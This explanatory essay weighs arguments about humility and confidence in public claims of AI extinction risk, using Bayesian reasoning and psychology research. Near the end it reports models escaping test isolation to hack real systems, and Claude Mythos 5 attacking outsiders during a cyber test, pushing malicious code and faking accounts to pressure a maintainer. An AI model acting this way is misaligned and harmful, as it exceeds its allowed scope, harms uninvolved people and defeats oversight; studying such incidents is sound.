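# Humility and confident claims of AI risk: arguments from modesty, from consequences and from evidence

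## What is being asked for when someone asks for humility about AI risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will kill every human being, or do something about as bad and as permanent. Some of the people who build these systems take the possibility seriously, and a few writers think extinction is close to certain if development continues as it is. Many listeners reply that such people should be humbler. Some of these critics find the evidence thin, while others doubt that anybody could know such a thing or worry about how the talk affects the public. They also differ in what they want, which may be for people to be less confident, claim less, talk more calmly or demand less of governments.

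The quarrel reached a very large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

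Evan Hubinger agreed with him within an hour and a half, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

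### "Could", "more than 10%" and "would"

A year earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had made a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They hold that if anyone, anywhere, builds one with methods and understanding like today's, it would kill everyone on Earth. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they write on their campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*. Their case rests largely on the difficulty of choosing which goals a trained system ends up with.

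These are three different claims, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others. Coxon's sentence is, strictly, about what other people believe is possible. It would be true if most builders of AI put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred. Hubinger gave a minimum probability for a period that runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's. Yudkowsky and Soares made an unhedged conditional claim with no date. They left open how likely anyone is to meet the condition, and they are campaigning to prevent anyone from meeting it.

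Some invented figures show how a reader can accept one claim without the other. A reader who is 95% sure of the book's thesis but sees only a 10% chance that anyone builds such a system by 2036 gets a risk of 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, from that route, which is below Hubinger's floor. Another reader, who thinks superintelligence is 80% likely by 2036 and would kill everyone in 15% of cases, gets 12% and so agrees with Hubinger but rejects the book. Hubinger's own figure presumably comes from a similar multiplication, since NDTV quoted him adding that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

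Some people conflate these claims. In *The contagion of fear*, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) attributed the "greater than ten percent" to Coxon and described Hubinger as agreeing with it. The number was Hubinger's, and the post that Cantrill links to doesn't contain one, at least as Axios quoted it. The mistake matters for a complaint about humility because "could" is already the modest wording that many critics ask for, so an objection to false precision doesn't apply to it. Coxon's tone was less modest, since he had also accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

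### Four things a critic may want changed

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Hubinger reported a credence above 0.1, and some critics think it should be much lower. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, a post on the blog Perilous Tech, Hamiel (2026) called the prospect of extinction soon "absolutely preposterous" and referred readers to a reply to Coxon by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry. But calling the prospect preposterous also expresses a credence, presumably well below 0.01, and anyone who does so needs to give reasons for it, just as Hubinger does.

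Other critics ask only for different wording. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) accepted that AI poses serious risks and that it is reasonable to warn people in public, but he objected to the figure. "Warning people does not require a made-up probability," he wrote. Hubinger could have met Gold's main objection without changing his beliefs, by saying only that AI could kill everyone and that this worried him.

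A request for humility can also be about tone. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) granted that anxiety about AI is rational but called the ten days of conversation after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible". The Fortune reporter who covered the post made a milder version of the same complaint, that such messages leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

Finally, a call for humility can be about policy. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against superintelligence. The security experts Hall (2026) interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* preferred tighter oversight of existing systems. One of them, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks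 harder than his own work. He suggested better security practice as a more attainable place to start, and someone who shares Hubinger's credence could take that advice too.

In practice, these four do not always go together. Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI, replied to Hubinger that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but in the same post he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". If Coxon is right about the executives, they speak calmly in public while their credences stay high. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted without settling on a credence. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explained that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. He reckoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability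 of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

People who ask for humility need to specify what they want someone to be humble about. Someone who tells Hubinger to "be humbler" and means "drop the number" has given him no reason to think the number is wrong.

### Three kinds of argument

The reasons that critics offer also sort into kinds, and the kinds work differently.

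An argument about the evidence uses facts or reasoning about the risk itself to justify changing a credence. Hall's article has a good example. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon said that incidents like this helped spur him to speak. Dinaburg said the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", which people have spent decades learning to fight. Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, was less comfortable with the comparison, since ten thousand coordinating agents are unlike any human intruder. Dinaburg and Aggarwal were both arguing about what AI systems do, so working out who is right would tell us something about the danger.

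A modesty argument is a reason to be less sure, based on the limits of the reasoner: disagreement, fallibility or a poor record of prediction. Gold pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, that no established field has a track record of predicting one, and that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. All three points could be true whatever AI systems turn out to do.

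A consequence argument uses the effects of believing or saying a claim as a reason to doubt, soften or withhold it. For example, in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warned that people who blindly believe the talk of extinction will miss other real risks, such as economic or social upheaval.

Cantrill's essay uses all three arguments. It opens with a prank from his first year as a student, when he and some friends announced that a virus was spreading through a packed computer lab. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost work in the week before finals, and some did not believe the pranksters when they owned up. He concludes from this that when experts sow fear, it spreads much more readily than any evidence that follows, which is an argument from consequences. He adds an argument from modesty, that Coxon is no expert on critical infrastructure, bioweapons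 or extinction. His argument from evidence draws on his own trade. Engineering requires physical action as well as intelligence, he argues, and robots cannot yet do what the extinction stories need them to do, nor do they seem on course to do it in time. Readers may finish the essay reassured without knowing which argument reassured them, and only the one about robots concerns the risk itself.

Arguments from modesty and from consequences don't always favour calm, either. Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. He looked harder at the danger from AI because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about it much less than about the climate. He also admitted a consequence-based reason for having put this off, which was his fear that reading about the subject would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid.

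How much of the public debate is of each kind? Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give part of an answer. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two language models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, and a third model compared the two versions with the source and made the final call. Every premise received one of five labels:

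- definitional, for what a term means
- factual, for what is true now
- forecast, for what will be true
- causal, for what leads to what
- evaluative, for what is desirable

The models also supplied unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one of them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

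Koçak and colleagues next compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that don't depend on any other disagreement. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots but only 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but only 10.7% of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 19.0% of the roots and 38.6% of the premises. Values made up 11.1% of the roots. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

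So these guests, at least, mostly disagree about the risk itself. The study cannot show how often people argue from modesty or from consequences, because its coding has no label for either. "Nobody has a record of predicting this" would presumably be coded as a factual premise, and "this talk distracts from present harms" as a causal premise joined to an evaluative one. Koçak and colleagues mention the complaint that extinction is a diversion from job losses and misinformation, but only as background. The essays of September 2026 are better evidence for these two kinds of argument, and a guest with three hours to talk may well say more about mechanisms than somebody answering a viral post.

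### How a consideration moves a credence

Two concepts from probability theory, the prior and the likelihood ratio, let us tell which of these arguments bear on whether a claim is true. A prior is a person's credence before they consider a given piece of evidence. Their credence afterwards becomes the prior for the next piece. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

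The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A credence of 10% means one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. Write H for the claim and E for the observation. The probability that H is true and E happens is P(H) × P(E | H), where the upright bar means "given". The probability that H is false and E happens is P(not H) × P(E | not H). Once E has happened only these two possibilities remain, and dividing one by the other gives the rule:

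P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

In words, the posterior odds (the odds after the evidence) equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone starts at 10% for the claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and a company is about to test whether its models try to switch off their own monitoring. This person thinks a bad result is 60% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false, so a bad result has a likelihood ratio of 2. It would raise their odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and their credence to 2/11, or about 18%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, so it would lower their odds to 4:63 and their credence to about 6%. Anyone who would find a bad result alarming has to find a clean one at least somewhat reassuring. The same rule applies to someone who is confident that AI is safe.

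Now suppose we learn that Hubinger's post has frightened half the people who read it. The post would have frightened them just as much if the danger were imaginary, because readers are responding to the post itself. Their fright is equally probable whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. The fright may still be an excellent reason for Hubinger to have written something else.

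Gold's remark that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI leads to the same result, perhaps more surprisingly. Anyone alive to check will find no such event in the past, whether or not one is coming in the next ten years. The remark is a fair reason to think that Hubinger's number rests on little evidence, but it does not show whether the number should be higher or lower, so a person who went from 10% to 1% because of it alone would be making a mistake.

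Indirect evidence can also have a ratio other than 1. Cantrill complained that the sheer number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence", and suggested that Coxon had caught his fear from somebody else. An expert's fear is evidence of danger if experts are more likely to be afraid when the danger is real. Suppose the ratio is 2 for each expert. Three experts who became afraid independently would raise odds of 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a credence of about 47%. If two of them were afraid only because the third was, the odds would rise only to 2 to 9.

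## What is the difference between being sure and sounding sure?

Listeners have to guess how sure an expert is, and how much that should change their own views, from the expert's words, tone of voice and perhaps a video clip. They often guess wrong, partly because people use the word "confidence" for both being sure and sounding sure. Julia Galef, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning, separates the two in *The Scout Mindset* (2021).

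The podcast interview *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (Clearer Thinking, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of confidence. Epistemic confidence is how certain someone is of a belief. Social confidence is self-assurance, shown in a steady tone, good posture, ease in company and a readiness to take charge. The two often go together, but a person can have one without the other.

Galef's main example is Jeff Bezos. When he was raising the first money for Amazon, he told everyone that the company had about a 70% chance of failing and that they shouldn't invest money they couldn't bear to lose. People invested anyway. Galef looked up the reasons they later gave and found that they praised his passion, intelligence and knowledge of the market. She recounts in an article for NBC Bay Area that John Doerr, of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, remembered a man with a boisterous laugh who came bounding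 down the steps.

The story is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Bezos got to 30% by starting from the roughly 10% of internet start-ups that succeed and adjusting upwards for his own talents, so an investor who knew the field would have heard a claim to three times the usual odds. We also don't read about the founders who admitted to a 70% chance of failure and raised no money.

Galef also relies on two experiments. In one, from 2012, researchers filmed university students working in small groups and asked other people to rate how confident and capable each student seemed. The ratings depended mostly on how much the students talked and how relaxed they looked, and hardly at all on how sure they said they were of their estimates. In the other, trained actors displayed different mixtures of social and epistemic confidence, and viewers judged them largely by their eye contact, steady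 speech and decisive gestures. Galef concludes that social confidence wins people over and that epistemic confidence "actually doesn't really matter", which is probably too strong, for reasons given below.

A speaker's confident manner can even make people overlook or misremember what the speaker said. Elon Musk repeatedly told interviewers that he had given Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance of success each, but Galef recalls that an early associate attributed his success to being unable to conceive of failing. A similar effect may explain why Cantrill remembered Coxon giving a figure when Coxon had only written "could".

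### Four kinds of speaker

Yudkowsky and Soares, who state their thesis without a hedge, are sure of it and sound sure. Hamiel, who called the prospect preposterous, is just as sure of the opposite and sounds just as sure.

Hubinger has low epistemic confidence in extinction but high social confidence. A credence somewhat above 10% is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive the decade, but he stated it flatly and publicly, under his own name, while working for a company that builds AI.

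People who are sure but don't sound it rarely become public figures, so this example is invented. A junior engineer is 95% certain that her company's monitoring misses half of what its AI agents do. She mentions it at the end of a meeting, looking at the table, and apologises for taking up everyone's time, so her colleagues may well soon forget it.

Gowers comes closest to neither being sure nor sounding sure, since he wrote that he did not know how worried he ought to be. Even he is an imperfect example, because a Fields Medal winner who publicly lists the gaps in his knowledge is self-assured.

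Whether a speaker is sure, or sounds sure, also depends on the claim. Hubinger is unsure whether AI will kill everyone, but he may be very sure that the chance exceeds one in ten. Galef and her interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, joked that 87% sounds more arrogant than 85%. Such a precise figure suggests a great deal of research, whether it is high or low. Gold's complaint about a "made-up probability" makes most sense as a doubt that enough research supported the figure, and he could have made the same complaint about 1%.

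### What listeners do with confidence

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, each of whom gave the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser's figures were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other adviser's were too extreme. A Wake Forest University press release about the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), adds that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers called the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and had been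 right more often.

This result is hard to reconcile with Galef's view that stated certainty hardly matters. The students chose between sets of probabilities for stocks, without social cues such as a handshake or a boisterous laugh, and they preferred the more extreme probabilities.

It was also a mistake, but confidence carried no information in Price and Stone's study. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested a situation in which it could. They paired people who would both earn money if they picked out the right face, gave only one member of each pair strong information about which face that was, and let them confer. The results fitted the full heuristic, in which people who know the answer are more confident and their confidence persuades their partners. The effect was much larger when geometric shapes replaced the faces.

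*Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, the team's article for The Conversation, explains why this can work. A proof in game theory shows that a group will end up believing the right answers if its members speak with confidence proportional to how sure they are, and are swayed by one another in proportion to that confidence. Unlike partners who share a prize, a financial adviser who wants the client's business has a reason to bluff.

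Listeners become much harder to fool when they can check. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser expressed either about 95% or about 30% confidence on average, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. After each guess, the participants learned the true weight. Here is how they rated the adviser's credibility at the end:

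| Adviser | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped advisers when they were right and hurt them when they were wrong. But it made no significant difference to how far people moved their guesses towards the advice, which depended on the adviser's accuracy.

A second experiment, with 377 people, took this feedback away from some of them. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Another group could buy feedback before each of five photographs, at the price of one ticket in a prize lottery. They bought it 1.58 times on average when the adviser was hesitant and only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident, so sounding sure put people off checking. Among those who never paid, a confident adviser moved people about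 twice as far as a hesitant one. Among those who did pay, confidence made no difference at all. (The buyers chose themselves, so they may simply have been warier people.)

When the public hears warnings of extinction, it is in nearly the same position as the no-feedback group. Nobody will get to watch five separate decades of AI development and check Hubinger's forecast or Hamiel's against them. A confident manner will therefore sway people whether the speaker is right or wrong, and an audience that knows this should deliberately discount it.

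When confident speakers turn out to be wrong, it matters how they showed their confidence. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and other psychologists reported two experiments in which mistaken testimony could damage a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's. But in some later work, overconfident people kept their standing after everyone had seen their poor results. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues suspected that the findings differed because people expressed confidence in words in some studies and through body language in others.

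In one experiment, 444 people online chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces, with a chance of winning $50. Half of them read statements by two candidates, one confident that he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other saying he had probably scored below average. The other half saw no such statements, but watched videos of two actors giving background information about themselves. One actor sprawled with his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke in a confident voice, while the other hunched, looked down and spoke softly. At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among those who had read the statements, but only to 67% among those who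 had watched the videos.

Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. A claim to have beaten most people is either true or false, but nobody can say what level of performance an outstretched arm implies. When they tied the body language to a specific claim about performance in a later experiment, it did count against the speaker.

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade" is about as open to challenge as a statement on this subject can be, because other people can compare it with his later statements, ask what it rests on and hold him to it. Gold would have preferred a warning with no probability in it, which would sound humbler but give critics less to hold against the speaker later. An executive who conveys with a shrug that everything is under control gives them even less.

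### Unsure speakers and uncertain claims

Sounding unsure did little harm to advisers' credibility in the second experiment by Sah and colleagues. Among listeners who had free feedback, accurate but hesitant advisers scored 4.27 and accurate, confident ones scored 4.41, a difference that was not significant. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025), which covers financial advice, product performance and sport, people inclined to reflective thinking judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed to warrant certainty. Advisers who made several predictions could also look more expert by varying their confidence from one to the next, even if their average confidence went down. Someone who is 95% sure of one claim about AI risk, 60% sure of another and 10% sure of a third might therefore do better with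 such an audience than someone who is 95% sure of all three.

Galef thinks it matters whether uncertainty seems to come from the world or from the speaker's lack of knowledge. "You have a 10% chance the chemotherapy will work" expresses uncertainty about the world, and patients accept that from a doctor who seems to know the subject well. They lose trust when the doctor seems unsure of the medicine. Lohre (2020) asked in a conference poster whether people can admit uncertainty and keep their credibility if they attribute it to chance rather than to their own ignorance.

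Speakers on AI risk are tempted to use the wording that listeners like best, which makes their numbers look better grounded than they are. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction sounds like an oncologist's 10% chance that chemotherapy will work, but the oncologist's figure summarises what happened to earlier patients, while nearly all of Hubinger's uncertainty is about things nobody understands. "I don't know, and one in ten is my best guess" would be more accurate, but he might well lose some of his audience by saying it.

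### When a tone of voice is evidence

All this concerns what persuades listeners. Whether a speaker's sounding sure should persuade them depends on how much more likely that speaker is to sound sure when right than when wrong (the likelihood ratio).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model sabotaged its own monitoring during a secret test. A researcher who was there says that it did, and sounds certain. If she sounds that certain 80% of the time when such a thing has happened, and 20% of the time when it hasn't, her sounding certain has a likelihood ratio of 4. The listener's odds should go from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 50%. But if she sounds certain about everything, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20%. The listener therefore needs to know something about her record to tell whether her sounding certain is strong evidence or worthless.

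In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) had 503 people judge the accuracy of news headlines. They measured how confident people were in each judgement and, separately, in their own abilities generally. Confidence in a specific judgement was associated with being right, and general confidence with being wrong. This suggests that an audience should pay more attention to someone who is unusually sure of one particular claim than to someone who is confident in themselves generally, although headlines are much easier to judge than the future of AI, and an opinion of one's own abilities isn't quite the same as a confident manner.

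Speakers also have to be willing to show what they think. Van Zant (2021) points out that giving advice is a social act, and that advisers who have to consider what their listeners want may depart from their private judgement. People usually suspect alarmists of exaggerating their worry, but Coxon accused executives of sounding calmer than they are. If he is right, a calm tone from an AI company is poor evidence of safety.

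Now suppose the company publishes the logs of the test. The listener reads them and can see for herself what the model did. The researcher was certain because of what was in those logs, so her certainty adds almost nothing to them. In symbols, with H for the claim, T for the confident tone and R for the reasons behind it:

P(T | H, R) ≈ P(T | not H, R)

Once we know the reasons for a claim, the speaker's tone is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the tone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost no evidence. Mathematicians, for example, give a lot of weight to a colleague's assurance that a theorem is true until the proof appears, but very little once somebody has checked the proof.

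There are two exceptions, and both matter for AI. A speaker may know more than they can write down, as people do after years of working with a system. And a reader who can't follow the logs hasn't really examined them, so the researcher's tone may still be the best evidence that reader has. Much of the case for extinction risk is public and in plain language, so how sure anyone sounds makes little difference there. But some of what the companies have seen in their own laboratories is hidden, and the public depends on testimony for that part.

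### Extreme confidence as a sign of bad judgement

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He repeatedly criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for overconfidence, arguing that the difficulty of predicting the future counts "against extreme confidence in either direction". Even at 2.6%, he called the situation very dire and encouraged readers to work on alignment.

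Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied that this misreads the book, which argues for the claim in its title. Whether readers should be more than 90% sure of that claim is a separate question, and Harms thinks that a layperson who finishes this one short book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made an error. He wrote that inferring from their confidence that they are irrational is an ad hominem. He also thinks that Bentham's Bulldog, who is more optimistic than the average expert, is arguably more extreme than they are.

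Harms is right that the charge of overconfidence has no bearing on whether the thesis is true, and the charge is also partly circular. Calling someone overconfident means that their credence is further from 50% than the evidence warrants, and nobody can know that without first weighing the evidence. People are rightly 99% sure of many things. Bentham's Bulldog did weigh the evidence, in five stages that multiply to his 2.6%. If those stages hold up, the authors are overconfident, but the charge is then a conclusion drawn from the stages rather than a separate argument.

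A better version of the charge relies on a track record. If people who claim near certainty about contested technological forecasts turned out, as a group, to be wrong half the time, that would be a good reason to give their certainty less weight, and a critic could use it without having any view about AI. Harms leaves himself open to this version. He defends the authors' pessimism as the product of many years of looking for solutions without finding any, and says that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing of that experience. Most readers don't either, so if the experience is to count in the authors' favour, readers have to trust the authors about what it taught them, and may fairly ask how good the authors' judgement is.

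If a reader learns that people are sure about everything, she should stop counting their confidence as evidence, but she can still count the arguments she has checked. Suppose she starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She reads an argument that training does not reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend, checks it as well as she can, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. She also gives a ratio of 3 to the confidence of two people who have spent years on the problem, counting only what it tells her beyond the argument itself. Her odds are now 1 × 2 × 3 to 9, or 6 to 9, a credence of 40%. If she then learns that both people are always this sure about everything, she should drop the 3 and keep the 2, which leaves odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%.

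For their overconfidence to bring her estimate below 10%, she would have to believe that they are more likely to warn of danger when there is none than when there is some. People who are merely excitable are just as likely to warn in either case, so their warnings aren't evidence of danger or of safety.

### Who is speaking, and what they have to gain

Doubts about expertise work in the same way. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher's resignation set off the whole debate, and regrets how little anyone asked about where the claims came from. The complaint is reasonable, but its force depends on what the speaker claims to know. Coxon wrote mainly about what the builders of AI believe. Three years inside two leading companies make him a pretty good witness to that, whatever his rank, but a much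 weaker one on whether the builders are right. Hubinger's estimate requires forecasting skill that a job in alignment doesn't guarantee.

Ball's larger charge is that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He argues that it has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and now seems to believe the myth itself. The real counter-argument, he says, "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". But neither a company's framing nor its sincerity shows whether it is right about the danger. To judge that, we need to examine the numbers and the reasons behind them. Ball also finds the fuss over Coxon puzzling because the warnings are old, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That history is a problem for the idea that the industry invented the story, since Bostrom was making the case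 years before companies had chatbots to sell.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction advertises the power of the product: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Companies that spend so much money need customers and investors to believe the product is enormously powerful. He thinks the warnings help to sell it, "intentional or not", but grants that the risks can be real. So Serazio can believe Coxon's insistence that "this is not a marketing stunt" and still think that the post was good for business.

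Serazio explains how warnings of extinction could work as a sales pitch for AI but gives little evidence that they do. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, in advertisements that offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If such warnings sold software, one would expect companies to use them in their advertisements. Investors may respond differently, however, and a warning might impress them without ever appearing in a television commercial.

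Suppose anyway that the incentive is strong. Without it, a company might warn of extinction with a probability of 60% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't, which gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 3. With it, those probabilities might be 80% and 70%, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. The warning is then almost no evidence, and someone who had relied on it should return to roughly their earlier estimate of the danger. They should not go lower, because the warning is still slightly more likely if the danger is real. The commercial motive also doesn't weaken an argument that people with no product to sell can make and check. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for a treaty that would ban the product. Hinton, as Ball acknowledges, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers more freely.

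Anyone who doubts the warnings because of the speakers' motives has to examine the motives behind the reassurances too. AI companies profit when customers and regulators believe their systems are safe, so their assurances of safety carry less weight. Even the security experts in Hall's article have an interest, since Dinaburg, who recommended better security practice, works for a firm that sells it. That interest doesn't weaken his argument that the incidents so far look like ordinary break-ins, because anyone can check it by comparing the two.

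## What does an argument about the evidence look like?

The claim that AI will kill everyone can't be checked all at once, but the usual case for it combines four smaller claims: that somebody will build an AI system far more capable than people, that its goals will differ from ours, that it will be able to overpower us, and that nobody will stop it in time. Other writers divide the case differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six steps and covers the period up to 2070.

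Each step needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating evidence of serious harm, or a brilliant result on some intellectual task, as evidence for the whole pathway. They add that extinction takes more explaining than disaster does, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some might adapt. (They also describe routes that these four steps leave out, such as people deliberately misusing an obedient system.)

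These are the kinds of observation that should change someone's mind about each step:

| Step | Would make it more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superhuman AI | AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors | Progress stalls for years despite more computing power |
| Its goals differ from ours | Models break clear limits when a task is hard | Good behaviour carries over to new settings, in tests that models can't recognise |
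| It can overpower us | AI systems produce working new technology after very few experiments | Slow experiments keep holding back even the ablest systems |
| Nobody stops it in time | Companies discover serious incidents months late | Monitors catch misconduct early and governments act on it |

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal website Lawfare. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which takes over the world. The first step of the argument, that superintelligence could be built, rests on more concrete claims. Some AI companies openly plan to build it and stand to profit from it, they could speed up the work by automating AI research, and nothing in physics prevents machines from outthinking people. Even if all these claims are true, they provide almost no evidence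 about what such a system would want.

The reviewer in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* thinks the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the claim that a superintelligence could overpower us. They guess that it would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. The reviewer replies that living things are too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone, so even a superhuman designer would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. He also thinks the book's frequent comparison to chess is misleading, because chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments have. A person can also match a chess engine by running a copy of it, and he expects people to have the second-best AI advising them against the best one.

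Kraus reports Yudkowsky and Soares's answers to both points. They say a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, run better simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also say people wouldn't know how to steer the AI advisers either, and that the machines might cooperate with one another and leave us out. This second answer fails if people can align the second-best AI, so the power step depends on the goals step.

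### Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

The best recent evidence about goals comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, of how well several models could hack. AISI asked one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

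The test was unusually permissive. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards, and had not told them to stay off the internet. The model had also described the maintainer as a "persona", so perhaps it had mistaken a real person for part of the game.

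Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own progress from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model carry on, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Adding a section that told it outright not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

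They also invented 100 scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0% to 8%.

An example with invented numbers shows how much findings like AISI's should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that some current models will attack outsiders, without being asked to, when doing so helps with a hard task. She thinks such findings are 90% likely if the claim is true and 5% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 18, so her credence should rise to about 95%.

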